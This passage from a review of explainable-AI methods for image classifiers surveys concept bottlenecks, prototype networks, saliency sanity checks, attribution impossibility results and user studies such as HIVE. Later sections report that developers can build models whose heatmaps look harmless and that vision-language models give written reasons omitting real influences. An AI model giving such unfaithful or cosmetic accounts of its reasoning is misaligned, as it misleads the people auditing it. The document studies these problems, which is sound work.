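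On the knee X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale of grades from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections with values already in the dataset, so the figure shows what a radiologist who made no mistakes could achieve. A patient who can't recognise a bone spur could read the model's explanation but couldn't check it.

Snow is not on the list of concepts, so the last step in the example cannot use it directly. The first step still can, for instance by giving "long legs" a high score whenever there is snow. To test for this problem, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and then shuffled the backgrounds. An ordinary network got 62.7% of the shuffled pictures wrong, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. The bottleneck helped because several species share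 each concept, so a given wing colour appears against many backgrounds during training. But an error rate of nearly half suggests that the concept scores still depended on the background.

### Matching parts to training photographs

People often identify a bird by comparing it with birds they have seen before, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network called ProtoPNet that works in a similar way. A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of numbers for each cell. ProtoPNet compares every cell with a set of prototypes, each of which is the list of numbers for a patch of a real training photograph. It turns the squared distance d² between two lists into a similarity and keeps the best match:

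similarity = largest value of log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) over all cells

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of about 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7. The model multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype head with a similarity of 6.5 and the wing matched a prototype wing with 4.4, and both counted towards the correct label.

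The idea is easy to grasp, but a full explanation is hard to read. ProtoPNet learned 10 prototypes for each of 200 bird species. The explanation for a single label includes 10 prototypes, the photographs they came from, 10 heatmaps of the matching regions, and a similarity and a weight for each match. The similarities do not use a standard scale such as 0 to 1, so a reader cannot easily tell whether 4.4 is high. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet with non-experts in *HIVE*. Pilot tests led them to hide most of this information and show only the pairs of matching patches, so their results apply to a simplified version of the explanation.

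Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, shortened the explanation by arranging the prototypes in a decision tree. Each branching point has one prototype, and the photograph goes right if the prototype is present and left if it is not. During training, the model splits the photograph's weight between the two branches, sending exp(−distance) right, so a distance of 0.2 sends 82% right and 18% left. After training, engineers can replace these shares with yes-or-no decisions without losing accuracy. The pruned tree, called a ProtoTree, has about 200 prototypes for the 200 species and needs about eight decisions per photograph. For example, a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye lead to "scarlet tanager".

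Working through a decision tree of 511 nodes was too much for participants in Kim and colleagues' pilot tests, so in the final version participants made only the last two decisions themselves.

With both methods, the viewer has to judge whether two patches look alike without being told in what respect. Two wings might match in colour, pattern or the angle of the light. The viewer learns more than from a heatmap but still has to guess which property the network used.

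### Altered images and similar examples

A counterfactual image is an altered version of a photograph that the classifier labels differently from the original. Suppose a classifier labels a husky in the snow as a wolf. A counterfactual might show the same dog on grass, now labeled "husky", and the viewer could see that the background mattered. In principle, software finds such an image by searching for the smallest change that alters the label.

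Without other constraints, this search produces an adversarial example, with changes too small to see. Practical methods therefore restrict the search to realistic images, often with a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture. The software adjusts those numbers until the classifier's label changes. The viewer then has to spot every difference between the two pictures. A generator trained on photographs of wolves in snow might change the fur along with the ground, and the viewer could not tell which change mattered. There may also be several valid counterfactuals. If the classifier would have labeled the dog a "husky" either on grass or with bluer eyes, a viewer who sees only the picture with grass won't learn that eye color also matters.

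An explanation can also take the form of similar training examples, which require even less specialist knowledge to understand. The software shows the training photographs that the network places closest to the new one, using the same kind of similarity score as face matching. If the closest photographs to a husky all show wolves in snow, the viewer may suspect that the snow influenced the prediction. But the network may place photographs close together because of features that people can't see, such as the camera traces that Ramos and colleagues found in CLIP.

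The closest photographs also may not be the ones that most influenced the network's answer. An engineer could test a photograph's influence by removing it from the training set, retraining the network and checking whether the score changes. Doing this for every photograph would take far too long, so methods that trace a prediction back to its training data estimate the effect instead.

### Reasons in words

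Vision-language models can explain their predictions in ordinary sentences, the easiest form for readers to understand. How an explanation relates to the prediction depends on whether the model wrote it before or after the answer, because these models produce text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the image and all the text so far.

reason first: the answer depends on the image and the reason

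answer first: the reason depends on the image and the answer

If the model writes "It has blue eyes and a curled tail, so it is a husky", the words about the eyes and tail could have influenced the answer. If it writes "It is a husky, because it has blue eyes and a curled tail", those words could not have influenced the answer, because the model had already written "husky". The description might still be true of the dog, and it might even describe what the model used to identify it.

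Even when a model writes its reason before its answer, the reason may not have affected the answer. The model still has access to the image when it writes the answer, and it might have answered "husky" whatever the reason said. An engineer can check by changing "blue eyes" to "yellow eyes" in the reason and letting the model continue. If the answer never changes, the reason probably had little effect. A concept bottleneck avoids this problem because the label depends only on the concepts. Koh and colleagues note that adding a direct path from the image to the label would bring the problem back.

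The reason may also describe a typical husky rather than the one in the photograph, much as the models in *CounterCount* often gave the usual number of parts instead of the number shown.

### Sketches and named heatmaps

Two methods from 2026 combine concepts with pictures. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses line drawings to explain a classifier of facial expressions. A concept bottleneck model first predicts muscle movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow, and infers the expression from them. Grad-CAM heatmaps locate each movement, and software extracts the lines of the face, favouring those in the highlighted areas. The software then adjusts 24 curved strokes over 1,000 rounds until CLIP's numerical representation of the sketch is close to its representations of both the photograph and the predicted label.

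In one study, 19 people described their thoughts while looking at the sketches and several other displays. They found the sketches intuitive, though some missed details such as the direction of a person's gaze. In another, 176 people saw pictures for fractions of a second, then chose one of six expressions. At 33 milliseconds, they agreed with the classifier more often after seeing a sketch than after seeing the photograph, but a plain outline of the face had the same advantage. With a little more time, people who saw the sketches recalled the relevant muscle movements better than those who saw outlines or heatmaps, including heatmaps that let part of the photograph show through. In a third study, ten people without medical training looked at skin lesions with sketches drawn over them. The sketches helped some of them notice warning signs such as a ragged border, but one participant found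 the sketches slower to understand than a simple outline.

These results show that the sketches communicate an expression quickly, but not that people understood the classifier better, because participants reported the expression that a picture conveyed, not what the classifier would predict. Zhang and colleagues describe the sketch as a rationalisation that uses steps outside the original classifier, and they did not test whether it helps people notice the classifier's errors. It could plausibly make those errors harder to notice, because if the classifier mistakes a sad face for an angry one, the method pushes the drawing towards "angry".

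Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, keep the heatmap but divide it into named concepts. A language model suggests visual attributes for each label, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a second model finds those attributes in photographs. ConEx calculates a direction for each concept, as TCAV does, but simply subtracts the average activity for other concepts from the average activity for this one. It uses the direction to locate the concept in a new image and combines the result with layer-wise relevance propagation. To decide how much a concept counts, it blanks out the concept's region and measures the relative fall in the label's probability:

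weight = (probability before − probability after) / probability before

If hiding the eyes lowers "husky" from 67% to 40%, the eyes get a weight of 0.27 / 0.67, or about 0.4.

In the user study, 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and tried to pick the matching concept from five candidates, each represented by sample images. They chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% for ACE and 34% for MCD, two older concept methods. The study didn't include ordinary heatmaps, so it cannot show whether adding concepts to a heatmap helps. The task measured whether people could recognise a concept, which is only the first step towards understanding a prediction.

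ConEx could miss some shortcuts because it discards concepts that do not cover enough of the object itself, which would seem to rule out snow around a wolf. Elisha and colleagues suggest that explanations grounded in meaningful concepts may reduce the influence of misleading background cues, but an explanation made only of ears, eyes and fur would not reveal a classifier's reliance on the snow. ConEx also cannot yet produce these localised maps for vision transformers.

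### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that hospitals, courts and others making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

Rudin's first reason is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to what the model computed. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Rudin shows two heatmaps of the same dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look nearly identical. She warns that papers that show only the heatmap for the correct label can make both the explanation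 and the classifier look better than they are.

Rudin also rejects counterfactual explanations as a substitute. A bank might tell an applicant that they would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. But the smallest change that would help can differ from person to person, and may depend on facts the model doesn't have.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, which is the usual defence of opaque ones. Her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful data rather than images. A model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 inputs. She also argues that a limited set of data usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes one that people can understand.

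She accepts that, for images, deep learning has brought major gains and interpretability is harder to define. Her main example of a solution is ProtoPNet, which she helped develop. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

### What interpretability costs, and whether the names fit

Rudin's first argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a model, such as LIME, and weaker against those that answer a narrower question. An occlusion test, for example, correctly measures how far the score fell when a grey square covered the snow, though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the snow mattered.

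Whether these models are less accurate than ordinary networks depends on the task. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as an ordinary network, probably because radiologists already use the models' concepts to decide the grade. On bird photographs, the ordinary network got 17.5% wrong, while the bottleneck models got between 19.9% and 24.3% wrong. ProtoPNet was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks it was built from, though it was more accurate when built from either of two older networks.

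Chen and colleagues closed most of the gap by adding the scores of three ProtoPNets, which together reached 84.8% accuracy on cropped bird photographs. Nauta and colleagues needed five ProtoTrees to compete with the best models. But five trees contain roughly 1,000 prototypes, so combining them loses the short explanation that was the reason for using a tree.

A more basic objection is that only the last part of these models is easy to read. The earlier part is still an ordinary neural network, which turns the pixels into concept scores or measures how similar two patches are. A bottleneck model can show that "curled tail" raised the husky score, but not how it computed the score for "curled tail".

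The label "curled tail" might not be accurate. When engineers train both parts of a bottleneck model together, they choose how much weight to give to correct concepts relative to a correct final answer. Koh and colleagues trained one X-ray model with very little weight on the concepts. When they replaced its concept scores with the true values, its predictions got slightly worse, which suggests that the scores carried information other than what their names implied. Correcting the concepts by hand improved every bird model except the most accurate one, though the researchers suspected that this exception was partly due to how they entered the corrections.

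Prototypes have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how alike the matching patches were and compared their ratings with ProtoTree's. The correlation was 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. They also cite Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that patches ProtoPNet treats as similar need not be similar in meaning, and Margeloiu and colleagues, who found that the concepts in bottleneck models can fail to match the real-world concepts they are named after.

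The bottleneck model behind SketchXplain suggests that unreliable concepts are still a problem in 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the model scored 71 for facial expressions. It inferred these from muscle movements, for which it scored only 60 on average and 44 for the worst one. Several imperfect concepts can combine into a good prediction, so the lower scores do not prove that the concepts are misnamed. But the model can identify the right expression and give the wrong reason for it, and people can judge that risk only if developers publish the accuracy of each concept as well as that of the final label.

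## Does an explanation describe what the model really did?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. A heatmap that highlights a husky's face is plausible whatever the classifier did, because people recognise dogs by their faces. If the classifier relied on the snow, a faithful heatmap would highlight the snow, and many viewers would think the heatmap was malfunctioning.

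People cannot judge whether a single heatmap is faithful by looking at it, because they would have to compare it with the model's computation, which they cannot follow. They can only compare it with the photograph and their own idea of a husky. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a heatmap's appearance is weak evidence of faithfulness by comparing heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, simple software that traces the outlines in a picture. The edge detector had no access to the classifier or its training data, but its drawings looked very much like some of the heatmaps.

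### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested the methods instead of judging individual maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back towards the first. At each step they computed the heatmap again and measured how similar it was to the original. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that describes what the trained network learned ought to change.

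A second test used networks trained on images with randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images, so their heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

| Method | What happened to the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Integrated Gradients | Positive and negative values changed, but the object stayed visible |
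| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changed when the weights were random |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed when the weights were random |

Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that neither method could help with tasks such as finding faults in a model.

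Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been scrambled. This is because the formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map keeps some of the photograph's structure. However, the signs of the values bore almost no relation to the original ones once the top layers were scrambled. A map that shows only the size of the values would hide this change. An analyst could also easily mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a genuine explanation.

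Later work disputed what the test measures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a map may highlight that object whether the network is trained or random, because there is little else to highlight. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients passed the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified changed when the weights were scrambled, but the results also depended on how the software chose the random weights.

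Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test favors noisy maps. Two maps of random speckle have nothing in common, so a method that produced only speckle would score very well. They also pointed out that scrambling the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the scrambling.

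When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image instead of scrambling the network, the ranking changed. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Binder helped to develop relevance propagation and so has an interest in that result, but the argument about noise is mathematical and doesn't depend on who makes it. The 2018 test can still detect a method whose maps ignore the network, but it cannot rank the methods that pass, because a map that changes more is not necessarily more faithful.

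### Removing what the map marks

Most recent studies measure faithfulness by changing the image. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Software removes the regions that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how fast the classifier's accuracy falls. It then repeats the test, starting with the lowest-ranked regions. If removing the top tenth of a husky photograph lowers the classifier's score for "husky" from 67% to 20%, and removing the bottom tenth lowers it only to 66%, the map has identified regions that affect the prediction.

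As with occlusion and LIME, the score may fall only because a picture with holes is unlike the training images. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this by defining faithfulness with two conditions. The explanation must predict the effects of a stated set of changes, within a stated margin of error, and the model's training must have prepared it for inputs changed in that way. Gradient methods fail the first condition because the effect of a tiny change is a poor guide to the effect of the larger changes people have in mind. Methods that hide parts of the input fail the second unless the model also saw such inputs in training. The paper is about language models, but its definition works equally well for images. Under this definition, a map can be faithful about one kind of change, such as greying out a patch, and wrong about another, such as recolouring it.

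*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 explanation methods across eight networks, using the same 1,000 photographs throughout. It scores faithfulness separately from localisation, which is how much of the heatmap's heat falls on the labelled object. The separation is important because localisation measures plausibility. If a classifier relied on snow instead of the labelled object, a faithful heatmap would highlight the snow and get a poor localisation score.

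*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested 11 existing attribution methods and found none consistently faithful. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, common choices for ordinary classifiers, did poorly on vision-language models. The study scored each map by its overlap with a reference region, which is a fair test of faithfulness only when the model used that region.

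### One attribution, three behaviours

These tests don't rule out a better method in the future. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved a limit that applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear, however carefully it is designed. An attribution is the number a method assigns to one feature, such as a pixel or a patch.

A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in the score from a baseline:

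φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − f(x′)

Here φ₁ is the first feature's attribution, x is the photograph and x′ is the baseline. Suppose the score is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. A linear method, in the sense used here, gives each feature the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that credits a feature with its average effect as features are switched on in different orders. SHAP uses an average over many examples as its baseline.

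The difficulty arises even with a single feature, such as the amount of snow, where 0 is none and 1 is the amount in the photograph. If the score f has f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, completeness requires an attribution of f(1) − f(0) = 1, however the score changes between or beyond those two points.

| How the score responds to snow | Attribution | Score at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 1 | 1.1 |
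| Reaches 1 at 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | 1.0 |
| Reaches 1.5 at 0.75, then falls | 1 | 0.8 |

A reader who sees an attribution of 1 will probably conclude that more snow would raise the score. That is true in the first row, but in the second more snow has no effect, and in the third it lowers the score. A more sophisticated way of reading the number wouldn't help. Someone who answers "rising" 70% of the time when the attribution is 1 will be right about 70% of the rising functions and wrong about 70% of the falling ones, the same as if they had flipped a coin weighted that way.

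The theorem extends this to many features. Linearity makes it possible to build a model as a sum of one-feature functions, then bend one of them near the photograph without changing its value at the photograph or at the baseline. With SHAP, the bend must also leave the average unchanged. All the attributions stay the same while the model's local behaviour reverses. The main condition is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain such bends, as neural networks are. If this holds, no rule that uses only the attributions can be guaranteed to beat random guessing on questions about how the model behaves near the photograph.

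Some later papers misstate this result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), for example, describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Integrated Gradients has both. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that attributions are useless for every trained network. But in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on image models, the methods often did little better than guessing.

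Plain gradient maps are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. A gradient correctly gives the effect of a tiny change, but *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that it may reveal nothing more. The paper calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs. If the model could be any smooth function, neither a gradient nor a counterfactual is informative, because the function could change direction just past the point that was checked. Both become informative when the model is known to respond gradually to changes. The proofs are for tables of data, and the paper leaves the consequences for images to future work.

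### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on a precise question and then querying the model many times. To learn whether a classifier relies on snow, an engineer could replace the snow with grass in many husky photographs and count how often the label changes. The engineer would not need an attribution. A company that runs the model can do this, but an affected person with one photograph and no access to the system cannot.

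Defenders of attribution reply that an imperfect method can still be worth using. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* criticises "explainability perfectionism", the demand that researchers settle every definition before anyone applies a method. It reports that different methods usually gave a coherent picture in practice, and shows that SHAP recovers the right answer for linear models and for models that add up one curve per feature. But a reader could check the behaviour of such simple models without SHAP, and the examples offer less reassurance about a network with millions of weights.

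Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, take a position between the two. They regard an explanation as a statistic, a small set of numbers that summarises something complicated, as an average summarises a population. A statistic is useful if people know which question it answers. Counterfactuals are useful in this sense because they show what would have to change to get a different prediction. Attributions mostly are not, because they are all supposed to show which features are "important" but give different answers.

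A well-chosen baseline can make the question clearer. For a medical scan, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) treats the same scan without the disease as the ideal baseline. With this baseline, Integrated Gradients credits only the diseased areas, and its maps get worse as the baseline moves from this ideal towards all zeros. This result partly follows from the formula, which gives no credit to pixels that are the same in both images. The approach also needs a convincing healthy version of the patient's scan, which another model has to generate.

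### Equally accurate models, different maps

Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. Even a single method can give different explanations for the same model and input. SHAP fills in missing features with values from a sample of other examples, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that drawing a new sample can change the explanation.

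Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, asked whether models that perform equally well also produce the same explanations. They used 1,367 AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. They took six existing image networks, kept their weights fixed, and trained a small extra network on top of each to predict the ratings. They repeated the training ten times per network, then compared the heatmaps.

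The best models' predictions correlated at about 0.63 with people's ratings, roughly 80% of the maximum possible given how inconsistent the ratings were. Repeated versions of the same network produced similar Grad-CAM maps, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Maps from different networks were much less similar. When the researchers made the maps by covering small squares of the image instead, those from different networks were on average almost unrelated, except for the closely related VGG16 and VGG19.

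Those two VGG networks had also learned to predict authenticity ratings by measuring picture quality, which works because people tend to find sharp, well-made pictures more authentic. After the researchers removed the influence of quality, the VGG predictions had almost no remaining relation to authenticity, while the other four networks' predictions kept a weak one. Yet the VGG heatmaps were among the most stable in the study, at 0.99. A heatmap can therefore stay nearly the same when a model is retrained, even if the model relies on the wrong thing.

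Disagreement between networks doesn't prove that any of the maps is unfaithful, since each network may really use different parts of the picture. Re Depaolini and Hasson did not run sanity checks on the individual networks, and the stability figures would probably have been lower if they had fully retrained the networks. Their results do undermine the common inference that if an accurate model focuses on the eyes, the eyes are what makes a picture look authentic. Another equally accurate model may focus on the background.

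If wolves and snow nearly always appear together in the training photographs, one accurate model may rely on the fur and another on the snow. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives a computer-checked proof that, in such cases, no single ranking that puts every feature in order can be faithful to both models.

### When the explainer wants to look fair

People can also manipulate explanations deliberately. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers have repeatedly shown that such manipulation can produce almost any heatmap while barely changing the prediction. This is possible because a prediction depends on the photograph as it is, whereas an explanation also depends on how the model responds to altered versions of the photograph, such as ones that are slightly changed, partly covered or faded in from black. Ordinary use of the model places few limits on those responses.

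Günther and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can build a model so that its explanations always look harmless, and other work showing that such explanations are hard to audit afterwards. A company whose face-matching system reacted to skin colour could, in principle, hand out heatmaps that highlight only the eyes and nose. The recipient would have no way to know that the heatmap was misleading, because nobody can tell a faithful heatmap from a merely plausible one by looking.

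A company could also mislead people without manipulating the model. Because explanation methods disagree, it could compute several heatmaps and present the one that looks best. It could also choose a baseline that hides an awkward cue. In Integrated Gradients, for example, a black baseline gives black pixels no importance. An explanation from a party with a stake in the result is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless someone independent can choose the test images and query the model.

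### Reasons in words

A vision-language model's written reasons raise the same problem, since a reason can be true of the picture without having affected the answer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* by asking four small open models whether a picture would persuade people of a message, such as "Make coffee at home". Three of the four were less accurate, by up to 8.3 percentage points, when asked for a reason before the answer. The models often named an object related to the message, such as a coffee machine, and treated its presence as enough to make the picture persuasive.

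Lee and colleagues separated three things that people might mean by a faithful explanation: the picture contains what the explanation mentions, the model's answer agrees with the explanation's overall conclusion, and the answer changes when someone edits the evidence the explanation cites. An explanation can easily meet the first two requirements and fail the third, which is the only one that tests whether the cited evidence influenced the answer.

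Training the models on reasons written by larger models raised their accuracy to between 72% and 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The new reasons matched the pictures and the answers better, but there was a trade-off with the third measure. Training on the answers alone produced about the same accuracy, so the models did not need good reasons to answer accurately.

Another way to check a model's account of itself is to remove part of the input. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a model receives an image and a text together and reports what it would have answered from each one alone. The researchers then give it each one alone and compare the answers. If the model reports that it would have answered "husky" from the photograph alone, but it answers "wolf" when the caption is removed, its report was wrong. The comparison is made across many examples, so it shows which kinds of claim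 a model makes too often rather than which particular claims are false.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes two errors in such accounts. An omission leaves out something that influenced the answer, and a false attribution credits something that did not. If snow influenced 100 answers and the model's accounts mentioned it for 30 of them, the omission rate would be 70%. Omissions are the greater danger for anyone looking for bias, because an account can be true and still leave out an influence such as snow or a person's skin colour. The paper reports that training on counterfactual cases made models' accounts more faithful, but the tests used language models and written information, not models that process images.

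## Can non-experts use explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones?

Even when an explanation is perfectly faithful, a person still has to interpret it and decide whether to believe the prediction. Only experiments with people can show how well they do this, and the results depend heavily on what the experimenters measure.

### Ratings, predictions and errors

Ratings of how clear, satisfying or trustworthy an explanation seems are the easiest data to collect. In the user study for *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw each photograph with its correct label and chose the heatmap they thought explained it most clearly and accurately. Someone who knows that a photograph shows a husky tends to choose the map that best covers the husky, so this kind of question measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

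A harder test is to have people predict what the model will do. In *AtomEx* (2026), 30 people studied scorecards for yes-or-no classifiers, along with six solved examples, then predicted the answers for new photographs. One scorecard gave 5 points if a group of image parts marked in red covered enough of the picture, and 2 points for each of four other groups. A yes required at least 6 points, which meant either red plus any other group or three groups without red. Participants were never told that the category was "beagle", so they had to use the scorecard instead of their knowledge of dogs.

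People affected by a classifier usually need to notice when it is wrong, not just predict its output. Someone may correctly predict that a classifier will label an animal "wolf" without realising that it is a husky. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç et al. (2026) had 200 participants guess an image's label from a heatmap. This shows whether a heatmap conveys a label, but a heatmap can also convey a wrong label clearly.

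Tests of whether people can spot a classifier's errors need careful scoring. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, a participant who believes every prediction scores 90% without reading any explanations. Experimenters therefore tend to include many more errors than the model normally makes, and the most informative studies report results for right and wrong predictions separately.

Ratings can stay high while the other scores are low because people get no feedback in a rating task on whether they are right. They see a highlighted face, agree that faces matter and feel they have understood. In the HIVE experiments, Kim and colleagues asked participants three times how well they understood the explanation method, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The average was 3.7 after the introduction and 3.8 after the task, then fell to 3.5 once participants had seen their scores. Several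 said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

HIVE (2021–22) consisted of 19 studies with 50 online workers each, 950 people in all. It covered Grad-CAM heatmaps, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet. BagNet classifies an image by scoring small regions separately and adding up the scores, and these regional scores also serve as its heatmap.

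Kim and colleagues hid the predicted labels. If participants had seen "wolf" next to a photograph of an obvious husky, they could have rejected the prediction without looking at the explanation. The researchers also withheld the right answer, and most of the studies used bird species that few non-experts can tell apart. This made the test fair, but with the labels hidden, a group without explanations would have had no basis for judging the predictions. HIVE therefore compares participants with random guessing and cannot show whether explanations made them more gullible than predictions alone would have.

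In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. On average, they found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible labels and had to pick the right label. They did so about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
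|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a right prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the right label of four, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the right label of four, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

If half the predictions are right and half are wrong, the first two Grad-CAM figures average (72.4 + 32.8) / 2 = 52.6% correct judgements, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

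The more encouraging figure, 71.2%, probably reflects participants' ability to recognise which label the classifier chose, rather than which label was correct. When the classifier is right, these are the same label. Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four labels the classifier had chosen. With Grad-CAM, they got this right 69% of the time when the classifier was correct and 54% of the time when it was wrong. But when asked for the correct label, they did no better than guessing when the classifier was wrong.

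Unfamiliar formats do not explain the poor results. After a short lesson, participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, yet their judgements of ProtoTree's predictions were not reliably better than chance. Knowing the correct label did not help either. In a version with everyday photographs, participants who were told the label did slightly worse overall, perhaps because they then favoured heatmaps that covered the named object.

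Participants still wanted the explanations, even though these had just failed to help them find errors. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before participants chose it over one with them. On average, participants required an extra 6.2 percentage points of accuracy for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving.

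Some newer classifiers give explanations that can mislead even careful readers. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, examined vision transformers that explain a label by pointing to parts such as a wing. When the researchers painted over a part with a plain colour, existing models still credited it with 75% to 95% of its original evidence, because the network had mixed in information from the rest of the image. A participant in a test like HIVE could therefore carefully compare two wings that had little to do with the score.

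### Would people notice a meaningless heatmap?

Explanations might warn people when a model relies on the wrong parts of an image, even if they cannot help people find individual errors. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested this with 1,058 online workers who guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most also saw a model's prediction, and some saw a heatmap as well.

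Each of the three groups saw a different kind of heatmap. One group saw Integrated Gradients maps of the model that made the predictions. Another saw maps from a different model, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. The third saw random blobs near the edge of the picture. All three groups saw predictions from the same model, so any difference between them had to come from the heatmaps.

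| What participants saw with the photograph | Average error (years) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and the model's own heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction and the background model's heatmap | 8.5 |
| Prediction and a random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Prediction from "Pat", an AI with a name and a picture | 8.0 |

Seeing a prediction made participants more accurate, but adding a heatmap made no statistically significant difference. A name and a picture worked as well as a real explanation. Participants rated the model's own heatmaps 5.37 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, and rated random heatmaps 4.71.

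Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's age guesses were to the model's predictions. Random heatmaps did not significantly reduce trust, even when the model was far off. One participant noticed that the model had done a poor job of finding the face but went along with it because the ages sounded about right. This was reasonable, since the model was more accurate on average than people guessing alone. The margin of error also doesn't rule out a moderate effect, as random heatmaps could have moved people's guesses away from the predictions by up to 1.5 years.

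Technical training does not seem to remove the difficulty. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) gave each of 166 computing graduates one of three kinds of heatmap. After reading the instructions and seeing two examples, 96% felt they understood well how to evaluate a classifier with heatmaps. In each of 12 rounds, participants then looked at heatmaps for three photographs from one category, estimated how often the classifier got that category right, and judged which of six photographs it would label correctly.

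| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss when estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Wrong judgements about photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical metrics on which it came first, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

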